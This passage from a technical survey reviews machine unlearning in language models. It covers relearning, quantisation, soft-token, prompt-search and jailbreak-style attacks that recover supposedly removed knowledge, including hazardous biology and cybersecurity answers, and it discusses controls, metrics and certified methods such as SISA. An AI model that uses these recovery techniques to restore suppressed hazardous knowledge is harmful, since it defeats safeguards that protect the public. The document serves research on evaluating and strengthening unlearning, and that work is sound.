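A later experiment with language models also suggests that the starting weights matter. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a retrospective on earlier work, describes two models trained to imitate one that lacked a certain ability. One started from weights that already encoded the ability and the other from random weights. Both learned to give nearly the same outputs as the model they imitated. When the researchers then taught them the ability, the first learned it quickly, while the second was about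 as slow as the model that had never had it.

### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why relearning is so easy. A language model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. They call these the dominant and minor components. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction $k$ is about

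$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the rest. Adding only MCU to RMU helped little, lowering accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. MCU worked better when combined with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones, and CIR, which filters common patterns out of each weight update.

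The comparison needs care because the methods started from different levels. On the cybersecurity questions, relearning raised accuracy from 20.2 to 37.2 per cent without MCU and from 25.9 to 31.6 with it. The rise shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction came from the higher starting point. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved each model at every stage of unlearning, attacked all the saved versions and compared those with nearly equal accuracy before the attack:

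| Questions | Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU kept its advantage, and on biology the relearned model did no better than guessing. However, the test sets were small, with about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions held out from relearning. The biology difference of 4.2 percentage points is little more than one question.

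Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of components to subtract partly by how well the model resisted relearning, so the method was to some extent tuned to its test. This probably had little effect on the cybersecurity results, which stayed between 31.3 and 33.3 per cent for every number of components they tried. On biology, a poor choice left the model easier to restore than it was without MCU.

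They describe the benefits of flat-minimum training as limited, but their full results are more mixed. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, flat-minimum training did better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions, scoring 28.5 per cent after relearning against MCU's 31.6 (lower is better). MCU did better on biology and on the dates of historical events.

Unusually, the study includes an adaptive attack on its own method. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. This raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 58.6 per cent for the model unlearned by gradient ascent, but only to 28.7 per cent for the one unlearned with MCU. Xiao and colleagues call this attacker strictly stronger than the standard one, yet standard relearning had reached 31.6 per cent against MCU. The attack may not suit MCU well, because most of the difference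 in activations that it is meant to reduce lies in the dominant components. A better-fitted attack would concentrate on the minor components.

### Newer repairs

Other repairs from 2026 aim to make unlearning withstand later training on unrelated or retained data, which could undo it even when nobody intends an attack. *DurableUn* (2026) trained unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 general instruction examples. Accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.8 to 43.6 per cent for the model unlearned with gradient ascent and from 3.7 to 11.3 per cent for SCRUB, but fell from 4.0 per cent to zero for the study's own method. At the same setting, however, that method's accuracy on the retain set was apparently only 4.5 per cent. If so, the model had also lost nearly everything it was meant to keep, and its resistance to relearning is little evidence that the method works.

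*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that forgotten knowledge did not return when models unlearned with its method, JensUn++, were trained further on the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues had used this kind of training to expose failures in many unlearning methods.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) records how relearning changes a model's weights, applies those changes during unlearning and trains the model to keep the target answers suppressed afterwards. When the researchers later trained the model to classify news articles, almost none of the forgotten material came back. The model also reached 85.2 per cent on the new task, compared with 82.0 for ordinary unlearning, so its resistance to relearning did not come from an inability to learn. However, the stated aim is still suppression, and an attacker may train the model in ways that the recorded changes did not cover.

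### Whether robustness to one attack carries over

A repair is more valuable if it also helps against attacks its designers did not have in mind. Fan and colleagues tested their twelve methods against four kinds of attack: quantisation, optimised prompts, relearning on part of the forget set, and training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics.

Methods that resisted relearning did not always resist unrelated training. NPO and similar methods, which push the model's outputs away from the original ones, generally held up better against relearning. RMU held up better than NPO against unrelated training when tested with multiple-choice questions. Resistance to optimised prompts was more closely related to resistance to relearning, perhaps because both attacks use the forgotten material. NPO may also have done well against prompts partly because its models had become worse at writing answers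 of any kind.

Fan and colleagues found that methods with a built-in defence, except LAT, usually did better against all the attacks, even those the defence did not target. This is the best evidence that repairs do more than block one known attack, but the researchers used standard versions of the attacks and did not fit a new one to each repair.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the experiment. Fan and colleagues found NPO more resistant to relearning than RMU, as Łucki and colleagues had. Xiao and colleagues found the reverse, with relearning restoring accuracy on the biology questions to 66.7 per cent after NPO but only 49.8 per cent after RMU. The teams used different models and training data, and each chose its own stopping point for unlearning.

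A model that resists several attacks of one kind may still be vulnerable to another. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried to restore forgotten knowledge to a language model, Yi-6B, after gradient ascent. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak and showing the model examples from the forget set all failed. Yet the study classes this kind of forgetting as reversible, because further training can undo it. Qian and colleagues had found that rounding brought back most answers after gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. The same attack on the same method can therefore give opposite results on different models.

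### An unsound approach or a rising cost

The repeated failures may mean that adjusting a finished model is the wrong way to remove information. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the main families of methods for language models and found none that produced a model equivalent to a retrained one. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests that the failures recur because unlearning installs a single inhibitor that suppresses all the forgotten facts, so training that disables it for a few facts restores the rest.

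Similar evidence comes from very small networks, whose calculations researchers can trace exactly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared the change in weights that erased a concept with the change that later brought it back. Training on unrelated material moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken. If large models behave similarly, their original weights remain nearby after unlearning, and further training tends to move the models back towards them.

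Repairs are arguably progress because they make recovery harder. On the cybersecurity questions, the same relearning attack restored almost all of the original accuracy after gradient ascent, but only a small part of it after MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU. No unlearning method can make recovery impossible, because an attacker can always train a model on hazardous texts. At best, it can make recovery as hard as teaching a model that never had the knowledge.

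That limit gives researchers a fixed target. Siddiqui and colleagues call a method tamper-resistant if relearning restores no more to the unlearned model than the same training would teach a retrained one. Retraining a large language model is too expensive for most studies, so they report only how much a chosen amount of training recovers. Ataee and Triantafillou used 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, and state that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Their results can rank the methods but can't show that any of them is secure.

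The evidence is therefore stronger for progress in making forgotten knowledge harder to recover than for progress in removing it. Making recovery harder is worthwhile for hazardous knowledge, provided that it stays hard for attackers who have studied the repair. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that a measurement of a model's internal state, taken before any attack, predicted how quickly forgotten knowledge would return. The more accessible the knowledge appeared, the fewer training steps it took to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But the measurement could not predict whether any particular fact would come back.

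## When a successful attack does not show residual memorisation

An attack can get an unlearned model to produce a supposedly forgotten answer even when the weights no longer store it. The attack may have supplied the answer, or the model may have guessed it or inferred it from knowledge it was meant to keep. Stronger attacks make such false alarms more likely, because an attacker with enough control over a model can make it produce almost any text.

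To rule this out, a tester can run the same attack on a model retrained without the forget set, with the same questions, the same number of attempts and the same scoring. Let $s_u$ be the success rate on the unlearned model and $s_r$ the rate on the retrained one. The evidence of residual memorisation is the excess,

$$s_u - s_r$$

provided that it is larger than chance would explain. An attack that recovers 60 per cent of the answers from an unlearned model and 55 per cent from a retrained one has shown very little. If retraining costs too much, a model released before the data existed can sometimes serve as the control.

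Many attacks on language models lack this comparison. In one of them, REBEL by Rybak and colleagues, the attacking model has access to the hidden answer while it writes its prompts. Deeb and Roger's test partly makes up for a missing control, because the facts it supplies do not help anyone guess the others.

### Attacks that can produce any text

A language model converts each token, or piece of text, into a list of numbers before processing it. Someone with access to the model's weights can instead feed in lists that correspond to no word, called soft tokens. A soft-token attack adds a few of these to a question and uses the gradient to adjust them until the model gives a chosen answer. Researchers have used such attacks as evidence that unlearned models still held the removed information.

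Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the attack also extracts answers that a model never learned. They used TOFU's fictitious authors and two Llama models, each in nine versions: one never trained on TOFU, one fine-tuned on it, and seven fine-tuned on it that had then unlearned a tenth of the authors by different methods. For each answer, they counted how many soft tokens the attack needed. If unlearning had removed the answers, the attack should have needed more tokens on the unlearned models than on the fine-tuned one.

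On Llama 2, the attack needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens for the model that had never trained on TOFU, 2.95 for the fine-tuned model and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned ones. No difference between two versions was close to statistically significant. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the attack needed only one or two soft tokens for every answer.

The researchers then used the attack to make models produce strings of random characters, which were almost certainly not in any training data. A single soft token could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce more than 400. A soft token in these models has plenty of room to encode such a string, since it is a list of 4,096 numbers and 150 random characters hold only about 980 bits of information. The attacker has to know the target text in advance, and the search in effect writes that text into the soft tokens.

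The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence by itself. The number of soft tokens varied so much between questions that a modest difference between versions could have gone unnoticed. The control is more convincing, because an attack that extracts every answer from a model never trained on data about the authors cannot show that another model has memorised that data. This does not mean that the seven unlearning methods worked, since Chen, Xu and colleagues point out that simple rewording defeats most of them.

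### Prompts and training examples that carry information

Prompts made of ordinary words give an attacker less control, but they can still carry information into a model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimated how much for the adjusted prompt search by Łucki and colleagues, which had raised the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from about 30 to 54 per cent. The search adds 100 tokens to each question, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the added text can hold

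$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Recording which of four options is correct takes two bits. Storing the answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions would therefore take about 1,430 bits, and the added text is long enough to hold them.

The prompt Łucki and colleagues used probably did not hold most of the answers, although a prompt could. They optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so most of the answers were not used in the search and the prompt could hardly have stored them. It more likely conveyed something general, such as how to respond to questions of this kind.

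Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimise a piece of text. When they added this text to questions for the original Llama model, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that the text injected knowledge, but it may instead have helped the original model use biology it had already learned. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, nothing had been removed from the original model, so part of a similar rise after unlearning may have nothing to do with reversing the unlearning.

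Relearning attacks can mislead in the same way. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on questions about authors it had not trained on. The fictional authors were invented separately, so facts about one should not help with another. Presumably the questions share patterns that make some options look more likely. A relearning test on TOFU therefore needs a control model that never trained on the forget set but receives the same extra training.

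Evaluators can also check how much the model recovers beyond the data the attacker supplied. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave an attacker part of the forget set to train on, and the model recovered little else.

The result can also depend on how the tester reads the model's answer. When Feng and colleagues used the prompt search by Łucki and colleagues, accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9 per cent if they took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, but 26.3 per cent if the model had to write the answer out. The second figure is more relevant to the risk that a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen. But testing written answers does not always make unlearning look better. In another test by Feng and colleagues, which measured how short a prompt could elicit each answer, written answers were easier to obtain after unlearning with NPO than before.

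Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set and report a limit on how much information an attack may introduce. They admit that counting bits is a rough way to measure this.

### Dates mistaken for membership

Membership tests on language models have produced false alarms of a different kind. In the experiments on photographs, researchers decided at random which images a model trained on, so members and non-members did not differ in any other way. Developers of large language models often keep their training data secret or train on all the data they have, so researchers have to collect non-members afterwards, often from text published after the model's training ended.

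WikiMIA, a widely used dataset, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since the start of 2023. Dates alone are therefore enough to tell many members from non-members, without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested programs that did not query a model. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a program that read only the dates identified 52.3 per cent of the members, and one that looked at which words appeared in each text identified 94.7 per cent. The best published attack, which did query a model, identified 43.2 per cent.

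Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack in this way on all eight datasets they tested. In a dataset of research papers, they labelled a paper as training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6 per cent of members with no false positives, while the best attack had identified 5.9 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members helped but did not solve the problem. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

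Other researchers reached the same conclusion independently. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences between members and non-members in six datasets, again without using a model. As a direct control, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia text that the developers had held out of training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. Neither group had been in the training data, yet the membership tests still separated them. An updated version of WikiMIA only moves the cut-off date, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that this version probably has the same flaw.

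A developer might remove some 2019 news articles from a model, then test for leakage by comparing the model's predictions on those articles with its predictions on articles from 2026. Even a model retrained without the removed articles would appear to leak them, because it learned from other 2019 articles and so predicts that year's language and events better. The developer could detect this error by running the same test on the retrained model, or prevent it by choosing at random which articles go into the training data.

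Overlap between texts also makes it unclear what membership means. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that texts outside the training data often share many phrases with texts inside it. If ten newspapers print nearly the same agency report and a developer deletes one copy, the model can still complete that copy's sentences from the other nine. An attack that flags the deleted copy has found information that the developer never tried to remove.

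### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A model may also be able to reconstruct a removed idea, because language models can learn from their prompts, for instance by following a definition that the user has just given. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls it "ununlearning" when a prompt restores knowledge that a developer has removed, or supplies knowledge that the model never had.

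They give the example of a model that knows what a cat is, and what "big" and "striped" mean, but has perfectly unlearned the concept of a tiger. A user can tell the model that a tiger is a big striped cat, and it can then reason about tigers. The developer could prevent this only by also removing "big" or "striped", but the model needs both to recognise a zebra. Similarly, if a developer removes every mention of bombs but leaves ordinary chemistry in place, a user can describe a substance with the right properties under another name and ask how to make it.

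This would work even on a model retrained from scratch without the removed text. *UnUnlearning* offers an argument with examples but no experiments, so it does not establish how often a model could rebuild something dangerous this way. That presumably depends on how much the user must already know. A user can supply a short definition of a tiger, but the missing steps of a difficult laboratory procedure may be most of what an attacker wants from the model.

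Shumailov and colleagues discuss only the goal of preventing a model from producing certain content. Ununlearning is a failure for that purpose, and they conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. But ununlearning is not evidence that the model still retains a record someone asked to have erased.

### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on a missing control. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 TOFU authors. They then used four methods to make it forget two of the authors, about whom TOFU has 40 questions. One method, AltPO, trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers.

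They first measured Forget Quality, TOFU's statistical comparison of the unlearned model with one trained only on the other authors. The score is a p-value, so 0.999 means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that 99.9 per cent of the information has gone. With only 40 questions, the test can miss fairly large differences.

Like REBEL, the attack used one language model to rewrite the questions and another, the judge, to score the replies. It used eight prompt styles, such as role-play, appeals to authority and fake system instructions. Any score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a success.

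| Model | Forget Quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Unprotected model | – | 87.5% |

These figures seem to show that unlearning achieved almost nothing. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) publicised the study on 30 November as evidence that unlearning can make a model appear to forget information without making that information hard to recover.

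Gupta and colleagues do not report an attack on a model that had never trained on the two authors, although they needed such a model to calculate Forget Quality. The unprotected model is presumably the fine-tuned one before unlearning, so it shows how well the attack does when the information is present, but not when it is absent. If the attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time on a model retrained without the two authors, SimNPO's 74.7 per cent would mean that about four fifths of the gap between the retrained and unprotected models remained. If it succeeded 70 per cent of the time, only about a quarter would remain.

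The missing figure would probably be well above zero. The study's main example of recovered knowledge is the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the SimNPO model gave as Kuwait City. "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model never trained on facts about him could easily guess this. Another recovered answer, that he is male, is also easy to guess.

The judge also counted some wrong answers as leaks. In TOFU, Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The SimNPO model's reply gave their jobs as architect and journalist, and the judge scored this reply 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and disagreed with the judge on three. Two of the seven replies that the judge had counted as leaks were wrong, and one correct answer had scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover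 a range of cases, so the sample does not give a reliable error rate.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer in the same order. But ROUGE-L can also give a false reply a high score, as the judge did. The false reply about the parents has 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the right order, and lacks only the three needed to make it correct.

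Some of the recovered answers are nevertheless hard to explain without residual memorisation. When asked how the author Nikolai Abilov had been influenced by his parents' professions, the NPO model reproduced the reference answer word for word, a long sentence about his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The AltPO model did the same when asked about the themes of his books. Neither prompt contained the answer, and a model that had never trained on these sentences would have almost no chance of producing them, so the control is hardly necessary in such cases.

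The pattern of successes also suggests that guessing does not fully explain them. Leakage scores were only weakly correlated between models (−0.02 to 0.29). If the attack had worked mainly on easy questions, the same questions should have leaked from all four models. However, an inconsistent judge could also have weakened these correlations.

The study therefore shows that at least some of the unlearned models retained some of the text they were meant to forget, but not that they retained most of it. It also covers only one model and two invented authors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not treat the attack's success rate as proof of what the weights contain.

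Plain questions in seven other languages were less successful, with only 33 of 1,116 replies counted as leaks. That figure is not comparable with the others because it uses word overlap instead of the judge. The rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but the measure may not work well in those scripts.

### How OpenUnlearning tests the metrics

Forget Quality and the study's other standard metrics came from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework. The paper also tests the metrics themselves, using 30 models trained on the TOFU facts to be forgotten, presented in various forms, and 30 trained on similar text without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a model from the first group than to one from the second, so false alarms lower it.

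The researchers then took about 400 unlearned models and tested how stable each metric's verdict was. They discarded models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their general usefulness, and those that the metric did not consider unlearned. A metric loses marks if it finds more knowledge in the remaining models after 4-bit quantisation. For relearning, they trained each unlearned model and a retrained model on the forget set and calculated

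$$R = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means the unlearned model's score rose twice as much as the retrained model's. The unlearned model therefore still held some of the information, even though it had passed the metric. The table gives the results for five of the 12 metrics, where the best possible value is 1.

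| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Word overlap after a jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership attack using the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest, did best overall. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. The membership attack was good at identifying which models had learned the facts, but its results on unlearned models often changed after quantisation.

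A more aggressive test is not necessarily much better at telling whether a model knows the facts. Adding a jailbreak to the word-overlap test raised its faithfulness only from 0.79 to 0.83. Given one model that had learned the facts and one that had not, the jailbreak version would still rank them wrongly about one time in six.

Dorna and colleagues also scored eight unlearning methods on forgetting, with higher scores for models that appeared to retain less information about the forgotten authors. The retrained model scored 0.31, and six of the eight methods scored higher. Gradient difference scored 0.97 but had the worst privacy score, because its model behaved so differently from a retrained one. Ranking by the forgetting score alone would have placed retraining, which is perfect unlearning, below most of the imperfect methods.

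The stability scores are harder to interpret than the faithfulness scores. Each metric selects its own set of apparently successful models, so two metrics may be tested on different models, and the scores also depend on which unlearning methods were available. All the tests used one small Llama model and TOFU. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran similar tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, and obtained a different ranking. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first and a version of ROUGE came second. Min-K%++, a membership test, came last in both studies.

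### When the retrained model is a poor reference

All these controls work only if the retrained model lacks the information, and duplicates in the data can undermine this. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found that MMBench, a collection of questions about images, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. If a researcher splits the entries at random, about half of the questions in the forget set also appear in the retain set. The retrained model then learns those answers too, so comparing the unlearned model with it can hide a failure to unlearn.

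A similar problem can arise with language models, because "retraining" in most studies means going back to a publicly available model and repeating only the fine-tuning. Chen, Xu and colleagues note that models released after TOFU may already have been trained on data about its fictitious authors. In that case, the control would contain some of the facts to be forgotten before fine-tuning began.

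After correcting such problems, the *Validity-Gated* study obtained a clear positive result from its control. It reordered the answer options in science questions that models had supposedly forgotten. The unlearned models answered 25 per cent correctly, compared with 6 per cent for a model trained only on the retained data. Guessing one option would usually score above 6 per cent, so the scoring was presumably stricter than marking a single choice, but both kinds of model took the same test.

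Even with a sound reference, an unlearned model's closeness to it depends on what the tester measures. The study examined 170 unlearned models that still performed well on retained data. Compared with the original model, 132 were closer to the retrained model in their accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, but 159 were further from it in their internal activations. A developer could therefore report success or failure on the same models by choosing a different measure. The difference in activations does not prove that the models still held the forgotten information.

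Thudi and colleagues' result about similar weights also means that training with and without a record can give the same model, in which case the comparison has nothing to detect. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that an auditor might then have to verify the procedure instead.

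## Guarantees that do not rest on attacks

Some unlearning methods come with a proof that limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some of these methods are exact and retrain only the part of a model that the deleted data could have affected. Others are certified, which means they adjust the whole model and add enough random noise to hide whatever influence remains. For methods without a proof, such as gradient ascent, SCRUB and RMU, the evidence of unlearning is only as strong as the attacks used to test them.

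### Retraining only part of a model

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Machine Unlearning*, which shares its title with a later survey. The developer has to plan for deletion before training begins:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
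2. Divide each shard into slices.
3. Train a separate model on each shard. Start with the first slice, save the weights, add the second slice, continue training, save the weights again, and so on.
4. To classify a new input, let the models vote.
5. To delete an example, go back to the weights saved just before its slice came in, and repeat the training from there without it.

The other models never trained on the example, so they need no change. The unlearning is exact, with both ε and δ at zero.

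Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, which requires storing about 1,000 sets of weights. The table compares SISA with retraining a single model from scratch.

| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

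SISA's speed-up shrinks as deletion requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. If the developer handles them together, 8 random requests affect about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 requests affect about 17. Accuracy falls on hard tasks because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a pre-trained model cut the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about 2 percentage points, but SISA then offers no guarantee for the data used in pre-training. SISA also cannot help a developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way.

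### One step and some noise

Certified unlearning uses a single, undivided model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* for linear models such as logistic regression, which base each prediction on a weighted sum of features. Plotted against the weights, the loss of such a model forms a bowl, and training finds its single lowest point. Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly and moves that point. The method estimates the new position without retraining.

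At the old lowest point $w^*$, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets this balance by the size of its gradient, Δ. A Newton step divides that gradient by $H$, the curvature of the remaining loss:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

If a model with one weight predicts the same number for everyone, training it on the values 2, 4 and 9 with squared error sets the weight to their average, 5. To delete the 9, its gradient, 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, is divided by the curvature of the remaining loss, which is 4. This moves the weight by −2 to 3, the average of 2 and 4. The step is always exact with squared error because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the weights, so the step ends slightly away from the weights that retraining would give.

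The next part of the method is a limit on the miss. At the true lowest point the remaining loss $L$ would have no slope, and Guo and colleagues prove that after the Newton step its slope is at most

$$\|\nabla L(w^-)\| \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, λ the strength of a penalty on large weights, $C$ the largest gradient that one example can have, and γ a limit on how fast the curvature can change. More data or a stronger penalty makes the bound smaller.

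Even a tiny leftover slope can reveal something about the deleted example, so the method also needs noise. When first training the model, the developer adds a random tilt to the loss, which shifts the lowest point unpredictably. Someone who later examines the weights cannot tell whether a small slope comes from the tilt or from a deletion. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the tilt has to be about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover slope. The leftovers from successive deletions add up, and the developer has to retrain once their total reaches a fixed limit. On handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped ones required the largest steps and removing typical ones the smallest, so the unusual examples that attacks identify most easily are also the hardest to remove.

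In a test on a million photographs of scenes, allowing more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 before retraining lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Only the final, linear layer was trained on these photographs. The rest of the network was trained on public data, which the guarantee does not cover.

### The link to differential privacy

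Certified removal is a weaker requirement than differential privacy. Differentially private training produces nearly the same distribution of models whether or not any single example is included, so a developer who trained this way could leave the model unchanged after a deletion request and still satisfy certified removal. But protecting every example in advance usually reduces accuracy much more than removing a few on request. On images of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1 and allowance for ten deletions, a fully private network was 22.7 per cent accurate. Guo and colleagues reached 71.2 per cent by making only the earlier layers private and using certified removal for the last layer.

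Differential privacy also weakens as requests accumulate. If a procedure has an ε of 0.1 for one person, the standard guarantee for 100 people together is an ε of 10. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because it still allows each person's data a limited influence on the model. The same objection applies to certified removal with any ε above zero, and whether it matters depends on what the person who asked for deletion was promised.

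### What the guarantee says about attacks

The inequality that gives a lower bound on ε from a successful attack also limits attacks when a proof supplies ε and δ. No membership attack on the unlearned model can then have a true-positive rate above $e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, where FPR is its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly labels 1 per cent of non-members as members can identify at most 2.7 per cent of forgotten examples. The limit holds for each example, not only on average, and it holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power. Nor can an attacker exceed the limit by processing the model further, for example by rounding the weights, searching for prompts or continuing training.

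An ε of 1 limits an attack's average accuracy only fairly loosely. The attack can still be right about 73 per cent of forgotten examples and 73 per cent of never-seen ones. The maximum is 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1 and above 99.99 per cent at ε = 10, so the word "certified" means little without the numbers. The limit also assumes that the attacker has only the unlearned model. An attacker who can compare it with the original model can sometimes expose a record even after exact unlearning.

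### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network's loss has many low points, ridges and flat stretches rather than a single bowl. Where the curvature is negative, a Newton step can increase the loss, and where it is close to zero, the step can be enormous. Deleting an example might also send training to a different low point, far from the old one. Guo and colleagues left models with such losses for future work.

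In 2024, Binchi Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair that adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, which keeps the curvature positive and the step short, as *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. But according to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), the proof needs a smooth loss and the smallest curvature at a unique best model. Practical networks do not have a unique best model. Some newer theory keeps similar restrictions. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) is restricted to the losses in its title, and the efficiency of the method in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) depends on a positive penalty on large weights.

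Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by using noisy fine-tuning, which a 2026 survey, *SoK*, describes as the typical approach for neural networks. One version works as follows:

1. If the weights are too large overall, shrink them to a fixed maximum length.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to every weight.
3. After enough noisy steps for the chosen ε, continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set.

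The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a retrained one. Shrinking the weights limits how far apart the runs can start, and limiting the gradients restricts how much they can diverge at each step. The noise gradually makes the two runs harder to tell apart. The ordinary fine-tuning that follows uses no forgotten data, so it cannot weaken the guarantee. The retrained model in this comparison has also gone through the noisy steps, so it may behave differently from an ordinary retrained model.

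The main tests used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, with a random tenth of the data as the forget set. The table shows how many passes through the data a small CIFAR-10 network (20,000 weights) needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

An accuracy of 50 per cent is poor for CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90. Koloskova and colleagues reached 85 per cent with a larger network that had learned from public images, training and unlearning only three new layers, but the saving over retraining was only 10 per cent. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20 per cent on that task, even with an ε of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy.

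### The price of a worst-case proof

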